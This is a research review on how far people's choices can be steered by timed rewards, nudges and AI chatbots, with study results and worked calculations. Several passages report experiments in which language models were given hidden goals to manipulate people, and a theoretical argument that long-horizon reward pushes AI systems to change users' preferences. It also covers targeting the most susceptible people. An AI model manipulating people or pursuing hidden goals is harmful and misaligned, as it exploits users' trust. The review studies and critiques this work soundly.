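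Some questions were trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Others asked students which cards they had to turn over to test a rule, or how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Only 1% of women in that example have the disease, so the right answer is about 8%, but people usually guess far higher. The researchers presented the card and probability questions in both an abstract and a more familiar form.

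| Task | Correct for $1.30 | Correct for $130 | Largest gain the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Probability, abstract | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Probability, familiar | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, familiar | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Students took 39% longer to answer when $130 was at stake, so they took the money seriously. They showed a statistically significant improvement only on the trick questions. Before seeing these results, 68 researchers and students familiar with such experiments predicted that the higher bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

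Another task comes closer to steering, because it tests whether a meaningless number can shift people's estimates. Each student used a digit of their phone number and their year of birth to produce a random number, which was either low (19 or 20) or high (80 or 81). They then said whether some quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate between 0 and 100. A high number raised estimates by about 30 points compared with a low one when $1.30 was at stake, and by about 31 points when $130, a month's income, was at stake.

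Enke and colleagues suggest that students made mistakes more because they approached the problems the wrong way than because they tried too little. An extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly. If the wrong approach is the main obstacle, higher stakes will do little to protect people from a steerer who exploits errors they don't know they are making.

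The two-button game differs because people see the result of every press. They can discover the other button's rewards just by pressing it more often, without any new insight, and extra motivation might get them to do so. Enke and colleagues also cite experiments in which higher stakes did change how people play against each other, often moving them closer to an equilibrium. A direct test would randomly vary the size of the rewards and whether the schedule is steering or neutral. If the gap between the two schedules narrowed as the rewards grew, higher stakes would offer some protection.

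### Beliefs move further than money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of steering with messages, using real decisions about small sums. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's language model Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

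About a third of the participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third chatted with a model that had the same hidden goal but was not told to use these tactics, and was told not to deceive them. The rest, who served as the comparison group, read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading, rather than to a neutral baseline.

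Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. One measure was how many of those who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. The researchers also gave people a chance to act on their views. In the American experiments, participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign, or stake an extra $1 on the investment plan they had just made. In the health experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

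The researchers report their results as odds ratios:

*odds ratio = (people who changed / people who didn't, with AI) / (people who changed / people who didn't, with cards)*

In the investment experiments, 327 people switched funds under the manipulative model and 175 didn't, compared with 153 and 282 under the cards. The share who switched rose from 35% under the cards to 65% under the manipulative model, which is less than double, even though the odds ratio is (327/175) / (153/282), or 3.44. The table gives the shares for all three groups and the odds ratio for the manipulative model, with its 95% interval.

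| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Investment: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
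| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The model changed what people did with their money much less than what they said they preferred. On policy and health, the differences in spending could be due to chance. The two kinds of measure aren't strictly comparable, because the belief rows cover only people who began on the other side, while the money rows cover everyone. The investment result is also ambiguous, because people staked the bonus on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured. Some may have staked it because the conversation made them more confident, not because the model had moved them towards its fund.

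The participants thought their money was at stake, but the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, which the researchers revealed only at the end. Participants therefore had no experience with the products and no favourite brand. In the policy experiments, they also couldn't leave the browser window to check what they had read. As a result, the model was probably more persuasive than it would be about a real fund that people may already know and can look up.

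The manipulative model changed more preferences on health (55%) than on policy (49%). *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. The odds ratio for health is low partly because the cards worked well on that topic, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may result from its safety training. The low odds ratio is therefore weak evidence that people are harder to steer about their health.

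Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, people in India were more likely to commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show that the populations respond differently to the tasks, not necessarily that AI steers one of them more easily.

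### Hidden goals matter more than tactics

Telling the model to manipulate people changed its language more than its success. In the policy experiments, a second language model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the two models changed a similar number of minds. Across all three topics and four measures, the instruction to manipulate made a statistically significant difference in only 3 of 12 comparisons, two of them on health.

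People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The automatic checker was also unreliable on difficult cases, agreeing with human raters only 57% of the time.

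Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much the same with another model, GPT-4o. They asked 233 people to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a cheap one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

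Some participants spoke to an assistant that tried to help them, which provides the neutral baseline that the Gemini study lacks. Others spoke to an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or to one that also had a list of established manipulation techniques. In the emotional cases, about 42% of ratings shifted to a harmful option with each manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the helpful one. The paper's abstract and results section give different percentages for purchases, which put the effect between 24 and 33 percentage points.

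The list of techniques added almost nothing to these shifts. It may have made people more suspicious, since 29% of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. If a hidden goal is enough to steer people this way, organisations won't need much psychological expertise to do it. But nobody in the experiment bought anything, and the needs and budgets belonged to imaginary customers. People may defend their own budgets more carefully.

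Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to participants. Randomised experiments will therefore rarely show how people respond when an AI tries to steer them into a serious loss. Researchers can still run experiments with large gains, as in Nairobi, or test whether an AI can steer people towards one of several equally good options.

### Likes as rewards

Social media provides a record of how people respond to rewards in daily life. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and of three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post as a button press and its likes as the reward. Since there is only one button, the user decides when to press it. The model assumes that people weigh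 three things:

*net reward = likes received − effort of posting so soon − likes missed by waiting*

In the model, posting takes less effort the longer someone waits between posts. But waiting also means missing likes, and more of them when the person has come to expect a higher rate. After each post, the model updates this expected rate using the difference between the likes received and the likes expected, much as the slot machine player updates a machine's value, and adjusts how long the person will wait next time. It therefore predicts that people will post sooner when likes come quickly.

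This model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average pace. When a user's expected rate of likes was high, the time to the next post was about 18% (roughly 8 hours) shorter. On the three forums, it was 8 to 18% shorter.

These records can't prove that the likes caused the faster posting. Past likes helped predict the wait before the next post, even after the researchers accounted for earlier waits. But someone on holiday, for example, might take better pictures, get more likes and have more time to post.

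Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people shared humorous pictures on an imitation social media platform for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers switched them from 0–9 likes per post to 10–19, or the other way round. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce, a modest effect given that the average number of likes more than tripled between the two conditions, from 4.5 to 14.5.

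The study supports one assumption behind steering with rewards, that people keep learning from them outside short money games. It gives much less evidence that rewards can steer people towards a particular option. The likes on the real platforms came from other users, and nobody timed them to steer people towards a target. The study also measured how soon people posted, not which of two options they chose. A platform can influence likes by deciding how many people see a post, but that is far less control than the laboratory programs had over the rewards for each button.

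### From published trials to large programmes

Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a different default. Research on them shows how much a promising effect can shrink. DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two large nudge units in the US, covering 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* recounts that the average nudge in the journal trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points. In the units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points.

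DellaVigna and Linos attributed this gap mainly to selective publication and the small size of the academic trials, so most of it probably doesn't mean that nudges work less well in practice. A small trial can usually find a statistically significant effect only if the effect is large or luck makes it look large. If journals prefer significant results, they will publish too many of the lucky ones. The nudge units gave the researchers a full record of their trials, so the average effect of 1.4 points in those trials, which is small but clearly above zero, is a better guide to what nudges usually achieve.

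In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected a collection of published results for publication bias. The collection covers more than 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. The correction reduced the estimated average effect of a nudge on behaviour from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. When the researchers used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11. For financial decisions, the estimate fell from 0.23 to zero.

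The corrected data don't settle whether the average effect of nudges as a whole is exactly zero or positive, a point the paper's title makes easy to miss. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in every domain except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average one barely does. Changes to how options are arranged had the largest corrected average effect, 0.12, but its plausible range ran from 0 to 0.43.

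A steerer who can test many nudges can use the ones that work best. The New York reminders, for example, had an effect several times the average in the nudge units' trials. Assessments of a steerer should therefore focus on how good its best methods are and how quickly it can find them.

Publication bias is less of a worry for the two-button results, because the organisers of the Choice Engineering Competition announced their measure in advance and the published data cover the weak schedules as well as the winners. It is less clear whether a real effect in a simple game carries over to settings where the steerer has less control.

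### Less control, many more trials

In daily life, people learn from other shops, friends and their own earlier experience as well as from the steerer, and this can quickly dilute the steerer's influence. Under the simple update rule with a learning rate of 0.2, each new experience with an option reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth. A reward from the steerer therefore has about a third of its original effect on the option's value after five experiences that the steerer doesn't control, and about a tenth after ten.

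Rivals may also steer people toward the opposite choice. A shop can time its discounts carefully and still lose a customer to a competitor's discount on the same day. But real companies don't have to reward both options equally. They can offer a larger reward for the choice they want, which may work better than careful timing but is closer to buying a choice than to steering it through learning.

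The steerer's main advantage outside the laboratory is the number of people on whom it can experiment. An online service with a million users could test changes directly on them and keep what works. The average nudge in the nudge units' trials raised a typical rate of 17.5% by 1.4 points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to detect such a change:

*people per group ≈ 16 × 0.175 × 0.825 / 0.014² ≈ 12,000*

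The service could therefore run about 40 such trials at once, each on different users. Effects too small for any laboratory study to detect would then be worth finding, especially if the service could combine several of them.

Testing this many changes can also mislead the service. If none of the 40 changes had any effect, the best of them would still appear to raise the rate by about one point by chance. A service that adopted its apparent winners would overestimate its power to influence users, for the same reason that published studies overestimated the effect of nudges. It could avoid this by testing each winner again on new users.

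Live experiments also reduce the problem of covariate shift, much like the repeated testing and retraining that Dezfouli and colleagues suggested. For a large service, model error may therefore weaken the effect less than it does in the laboratory, while limited control weakens it more. It isn't clear which difference matters more, but that probably depends on how much of a person's relevant experience passes through the service.

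### What a field test would have to separate

Neither the social media records nor the nudge trials isolate the effect of steering people through learning. Lindström and colleagues observed real users but couldn't control how many likes they received on the platforms. The nudge trials measured how people responded when choices were presented differently, but didn't use a program to time rewards based on each person's earlier choices.

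A suitable field test would need volunteers who repeatedly choose between two equally good options in an ordinary app, and the same number of rewards on each option for everyone. The researchers would randomly assign the volunteers to three groups:

- One group would receive rewards at random times, as the neutral baseline.
- Another would receive rewards timed by a learning system that responds to their choices.
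- The last would receive copies of the reward sequences that the system had produced for other people.

The difference in target share between the learning system's group and the random group would measure steerability in a real setting. Comparing the target share in the learning system's group with that in the group given copied sequences would show how much the system gains by reacting to the individual. The volunteers could still use other apps and talk to friends, so the result would include influences that the laboratory leaves out.

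The same trial could also test the value of data by comparing a version of the system trained on a few hundred people's records with one trained on millions.

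## Measuring effects over weeks and months

Unlike a laboratory program, a steerer that meets the same person every day for months can learn how that person responds, repeat small pushes, and wait for habits to form. But over those months, earlier effects fade, novelty wears off, and people's tastes change for reasons unrelated to the steerer. Small errors in its model of the person can also build up over many choices unless it keeps correcting them.

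### How small pushes add up

Suppose a steerer adds 2 points to a person's target share every week, and 80% of the total effect carries over from one week to the next:

*effect this week = 0.8 × effect last week + 2*

The effect is 2 points in the first week, 3.6 in the second and 4.88 in the third. It then grows more and more slowly and levels off at 10 points, because at that level 2 points fade every week, exactly as many as the steerer adds. In general:

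*limit = weekly push / (1 − share that carries over)*

The table compares this case with two others. In one, each push is 10% weaker than the last because the novelty wears off. In the other, 90% of the effect carries over.

| Week | 80% carries over | 80% carries over, pushes weaken | 90% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
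| 26 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 18.7 |

When the pushes weaken, the effect peaks at 5.4 points in the sixth week and then shrinks, even though the steerer keeps pushing. After four weeks, the three cases are only 2 points apart, so a month-long trial could easily fail to distinguish them, but after half a year they are much further apart.

More data could help a steerer push harder or find pushes that last longer. Making each push 10% stronger raises the limit from 10 points to 11, and so does increasing the carry-over share from 80% to about 82%. But longer-lasting pushes take more time to find, because the steerer has to wait to see which effects fade.

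### What remains of a changed opinion

The best evidence on how effects fade comes from research on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each week, 79 to 82% of it carried over from one week to the next, close to the 80% in the example.

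But a single follow-up can't show whether the effect faded steadily. Perhaps about 60% of it disappeared within days and the other 40% was permanent. In that case, a weekly push of 2 points would leave a permanent 0.8 points each time, and the total would reach about 42 points after a year instead of levelling off at 10. A second follow-up after three months could distinguish the two cases, because only about 5% of the original effect would remain if it faded steadily, compared with 40% if that part was permanent.

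Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment tests repeated pushes more directly. It had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. If 80% of the effect carries over each week, eight equal weekly pushes add up to about four times a single one. Each week's push would then have been about a fortieth as strong as an open conversation, which is too weak for repetition to add much.

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, report that manipulative wording still affected people a week later, but their evidence is weak. They showed 120 people both manipulative and neutral replies from a language model, and scored persistence on an index from 0 to 1, using a model adapted from the study of epidemics. After a week, the index was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral replies. Because the neutral replies contained no manipulation, much of the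 score must come from something else.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated use or personalisation does more to change how people respond to an AI adviser. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One kept no information between conversations, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

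As the days went on, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness, or to how fast they grew, so repeated exposure seems to have mattered more. But every participant talked to an AI, so the experiment can't rule out that people became more generous in their ratings as they got used to the questions.

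There were some exceptions:

- After the first conversation, people with either personalised model were less ready to take its advice, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version. The survey group then caught up faster than the unpersonalised group, and the trend implies that its gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.
- People disclosed more about themselves each day, and the number of disclosures grew fastest with the memory version. Yet people in that group didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than the others did.
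- By the end, people with the unpersonalised and memory versions were less comfortable asking other people for advice than they had been at the start. Those with the survey version remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have resisted advice from a model that seemed to know them too soon. This can't explain the result for the memory version, because that version had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised models received extra instructions on tailoring their replies, and those instructions may have made the advice less appealing.

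After the last conversation, the researchers tested whether people relied on the AI too much. Participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip, and expected to earn 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, plus $2 if all 20 were plausible. An AI assistant suggested 20 uses. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the unpersonalised group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, which may simply have been good judgement.

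This task is closer to a real choice than the ratings are, because people believed their answers affected their pay. But it tests only the effect of personalisation. To find out whether five days of use made people rely more on the AI, the researchers would have needed a group that did the task without any earlier conversations.

### Effects that come early and effects that grow

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The steering vectors in the title are adjustments to the model's internal activity, which the researchers used to make the chatbot anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

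In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People grew tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. A company that chose between them after a single conversation would overestimate how much people would like the warm one a month later.

Participants' sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm models made this pattern more common, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people who used them. Four weeks with a warm model did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

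At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group that had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The share of people who said goodbye didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold models.

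Many of the effects appeared early and grew only moderately. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. By comparison, the effect roughly triples over that time in the simple example with 80% carrying over. Whether people saw the AI as more of a friend or a tool also settled within a week. But some changes needed repetition. Four weeks with a warm model made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while one conversation had no significant effect a month later.

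### Feelings change more than behaviour

People who come to trust an AI may be easier for it to influence later, but trusting it more doesn't necessarily change what they choose. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or decide without a discussion. People found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but they gave about the same amount in all three groups.

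The same gap appears over longer periods. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 Americans into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI, which affirmed one group's views, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. The fourth group used no AI. People with the affirming AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with others. Their preference for the AI's advice shifted early and then stayed about the same, so this trial also gives little sign that effects keep growing.

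An AI's design can influence people's behaviour, including how long they spend using it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice, about 40% more. Average use hardly changed over the month, though, so people didn't seem to want more of it as time went on.

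In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether using one at all made people lonelier.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, come closest to measuring choices in daily life. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these subjects said they had followed its advice. Even when the advice had serious or hard-to-reverse consequences, people reported following it in more than 60% of cases.

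In the comparison group, which had talked about hobbies, 59.5% of people said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 75.6% in the other group. Most of the 75.6% is therefore not evidence of special influence. The remaining gap of 16 points doesn't measure steerability either, because the AI wasn't trying to move everyone towards the same target and some people may have done what they already intended to do. The actions were also self-reported and unverified. Access to personal information raised the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, but it seemed to make people less ready to take advice at the start of the five-day study. People's stated readiness to follow advice may therefore be a poor guide to what they later say they did.

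### Habits that outlast a reward

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record how long about 2,000 American adults spent on their phones. They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. These participants' use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

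Most of the initial drop was a response to the money. The later drops of 19 and 12 minutes are better evidence of habit, because the payments had ended by then. If the habit faded at a steady rate between those two periods, about 86% of it carried over each week, slightly more than in the persuasion study. Rewards can therefore change daily behaviour for weeks after they end. But 40% of the participants had wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, so the payments helped many of them do something they already wanted to do. Steering people against their wishes may leave a weaker habit.

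Habits can also make a small influence larger. When the researchers gave people a tool for setting daily time limits, use fell by 22 minutes a day, which suggests that people had been using the apps at least that much more than they intended. In their model, the full effect of weak self-control is 48 minutes a day, because each day's extra use also increases the desire for more later. Habit therefore roughly doubles the immediate effect, although this figure depends on assuming that habits fade at a steady rate.

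People knew about the habit but did little to counter it. They correctly predicted that using the apps less during the paid weeks would lower their use afterwards. Yet when they learned about the payments three weeks in advance, they barely cut down early to make the change easier. Their response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for the habit.

Apps have changed since the 2020 experiment. In a later brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same researchers note that short videos have become far more popular and may be among the most engaging features of social media. The 2020 figures may therefore be too low for today's apps, but they are not direct evidence of how much the newer features add.

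The payments influenced measured behaviour for nine weeks, three while they lasted and six afterwards. But people knew about these payments, which were not timed to steer their choices. The longest demonstration of steering by timed rewards appears to be a single session of the two-button game, with 100 presses. The experiments with hidden goals, such as the one on investments, also measured choices only in the session where the conversation took place. No one has tested whether a steerer could keep influencing people's choices for months.

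### When a system changes what people want

A system rewarded for results over a long period can gain by changing what people want and then satisfying their new wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him one. This turns him into a believer, and he then values each further conspiracy theory at 100 points. If the system earns nothing by leaving him alone, its total is:

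*total after n conspiracy theories = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)*

The system breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards. If its training rewards only the next step, it scores highest by leaving Bob alone. If training rewards the total over 30 steps, it can earn 2,800 points by converting him. The incentive to manipulate Bob comes from adding up his reactions over time, so nobody has to tell the system to do it.

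Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't switch back. If the system scores even slightly higher per step after the change, then causing the change raises its total score over a long enough period. For example, if a change loses the system 100 points and then gains it one extra point a day, it makes up the loss after 100 days.

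The proof concerns which strategy would be rewarded, not whether real systems have learned it. A system has to discover such a strategy during training, and it can't if the training covers too short a period. But rewarding only immediate results isn't a reliable safeguard. Clickbait gets clicks now but wears down people's trust later, so a system that ignores the future will keep using it, while one that accounts for the later loss will avoid it.

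Steerability is also harder to measure when preferences change, because people's choices can drift over six months even if nobody steers them. Studies therefore need to follow a neutral comparison group for the whole period, and a measurement at the start can't replace it.

A neutral baseline may be hard to define. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. But a video service has no obvious way to do nothing. It could show random videos, the newest ones or none at all, and each might shape people's tastes differently. How strong the system's influence appears could therefore depend on which baseline is used.

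Asking people at the end whether they are happy with their choices doesn't solve the problem, because the converted Bob would say yes even though his earlier self would have objected. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some questionable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. Researchers who run a long trial can at least ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome, then compare the answers with how they actually change.

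## Finding out who can be steered and what personal data adds

The laboratory programs drew about 70% of people's presses to the target, but that is an average, and individuals may be far from it. George and colleagues, who studied how steering changes people's responses to rewards, classed 36% of their subjects as resistant. Suppose the same share of the people who played against Dezfouli and colleagues' neural network stayed at 50%. The target share among everyone else was then:

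*(70 − 0.36 × 50) / 0.64 ≈ 81%*

Their steerability would be about 31 points instead of 20. The spread of results under RaCaS fits such a split. If 36% of people were at 50% and the rest at 81%, individual shares would typically lie about 16 points from the average, including chance variation in each person's 100 presses. The actual figure was about 17. But the same spread could arise if people varied smoothly around 70%, or if early luck sent similar people in different directions.

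It is also hard to tell whether one person is resistant. A resistant person might have a 50% chance of pressing either button under any schedule. If researchers compare 100 of this person's presses under a neutral schedule with 100 under a steering schedule, the share of presses on the target button will differ by more than 7 percentage points about a third of the time, just by chance. The share of people who count as resistant therefore depends on how long researchers watch them and the cutoff they choose.

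### When personal data helps

Personal data can help a steerer choose the right treatment for each person, such as a message or a reward schedule. It helps only if the best treatment varies from person to person and the data show which one suits whom. In this example, each number is how many points a message moves people in one of two equal-sized groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
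| Message A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Message B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Message C | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

A steerer who knows nothing about people can send everyone the same message, A or B, and move them by 6 points on average. A steerer who always knows which group a person belongs to can move everyone by 10 points. If the data identify the correct group for 75% of people, the average effect is 8 points (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2). If the data identify the correct group for fewer than half, sending everyone the same message works better.

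If only A and C were available, personal data wouldn't help the steerer choose between them, because A works better on both groups. This is true even though group 1 is at least five times as easy to move as group 2.

Knowing who is easiest to steer still helps someone who can't reach everyone. Athey and colleagues' estimates for 2017 imply that reminding only the half of New York students with the largest expected response would have achieved almost three quarters of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with half the benefit if the students had been chosen at random. Those reminders were meant to help, but the same calculation applies to anyone who wants to target the most susceptible people.

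### Predicting susceptibility from earlier choices

George and colleagues tried to identify susceptible people from their choices before any steering began. They fitted small neural networks, each with an internal state of only four numbers, to people's choices in the two-button game and in a task where people have to hold back a habitual response. They then calculated each fixed point, the preference at which someone would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as pressing a button and getting nothing. They express it in log odds, which are zero when both options are equally likely.

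In the two-button game, the fixed point for unrewarded presses of one button moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under steering. If these are the log odds of pressing that button again, as seems likely, the chance rose from 44% to 75%, so people would keep favouring the button after it stopped giving rewards. George and colleagues report in a second abstract that the fixed points for rewarded presses did not change significantly. These results fit the tactics of Dezfouli and colleagues' program, which gave fewer rewards once a simulated player had settled on the target.

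People's fixed points before steering predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Susceptibility was 0.86 units lower for each extra unit of log odds at the start, and the resistant people had been nearly indifferent between the options. The starting point accounts for 36% of the variation in susceptibility between people, so knowing it would be useful to a steerer.

But some or all of this correlation may come from the way the researchers calculated it. They may have measured susceptibility as a change in the fixed point:

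*susceptibility = fixed point under steering − fixed point before steering*

If so, the starting value is part of both quantities in the correlation. An error that makes someone's starting value too low also makes their change look too large. Even if the starting value were unrelated to where people ended up, and both varied equally, the correlation would be −0.71, with a slope of −1. The reported figures are not far from that, and would imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between people's fixed points before and during steering.

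The same pattern would appear if steering really brought everyone to about the same preference. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure each person's starting value twice, use one measurement to predict susceptibility, and use the other to calculate the change.

The website of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, lists the paper twice with different abstracts. Neither abstract specifies the number of subjects, the source of the data, or whether the paper belonged to the main conference or a workshop. The two tasks match those in the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, but the people steered there had not played a neutral game first. If George and colleagues used that study's records, they must have estimated individual susceptibility indirectly, perhaps by simulation.

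### Auditing users' logs

George and colleagues propose using fixed points to detect steering. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log of choices and rewards, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices of a given option, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the range found in people who were not being steered.

Such an audit would probably work better for widespread steering than for steering aimed at a few people. Suppose it flags 90% of people who are being steered and 5% of those who aren't. If a service with a million users steers half of them, about 95% of the flags will be correct. If the service steers only 1,000, the audit will flag 900 of them along with about 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flags will be correct.

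Drift can also have innocent causes. For example, someone who has found a favourite café will keep going there after a few disappointing meals. An auditor would therefore need a comparison group that uses a similar service without steering. The method also carries a risk, because a steerer, who usually holds the logs, could use the same calculation to find vulnerable people to approach.

### Do these traits carry over to other situations?

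A company that measures how someone learns in one app can use the result elsewhere only if it reflects a stable trait. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, in which 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In one task, they learned which flower each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for a gold coin that switched between two boxes without warning. In the third, which also tested memory, they learned which button went with each of several pictures.

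The average learning rate after a reward was 0.22 with the butterflies, 0.77 with the boxes and 0.07 in the memory task. It varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Under the simple update rule, these differences would matter a great deal to someone trying to steer people. At a rate of 0.77, three new experiences with an option remove almost all the effect of an earlier reward, whereas about 80% of it remains at a rate of 0.07.

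People's positions relative to one another carried over slightly better between tasks. After accounting for age, people whose learning rate was one standard deviation above average with the butterflies tended to be 0.13 standard deviations above average with the boxes and 0.23 above in the memory task. How randomly people chose carried over about as weakly, with corresponding figures of 0.28 for the boxes and 0.19 for the memory task. Neither measure showed a significant link between the boxes and the memory task, the two least similar tasks. The paper's abstract says that learning rates showed no evidence of carrying over, which goes further than these results do.

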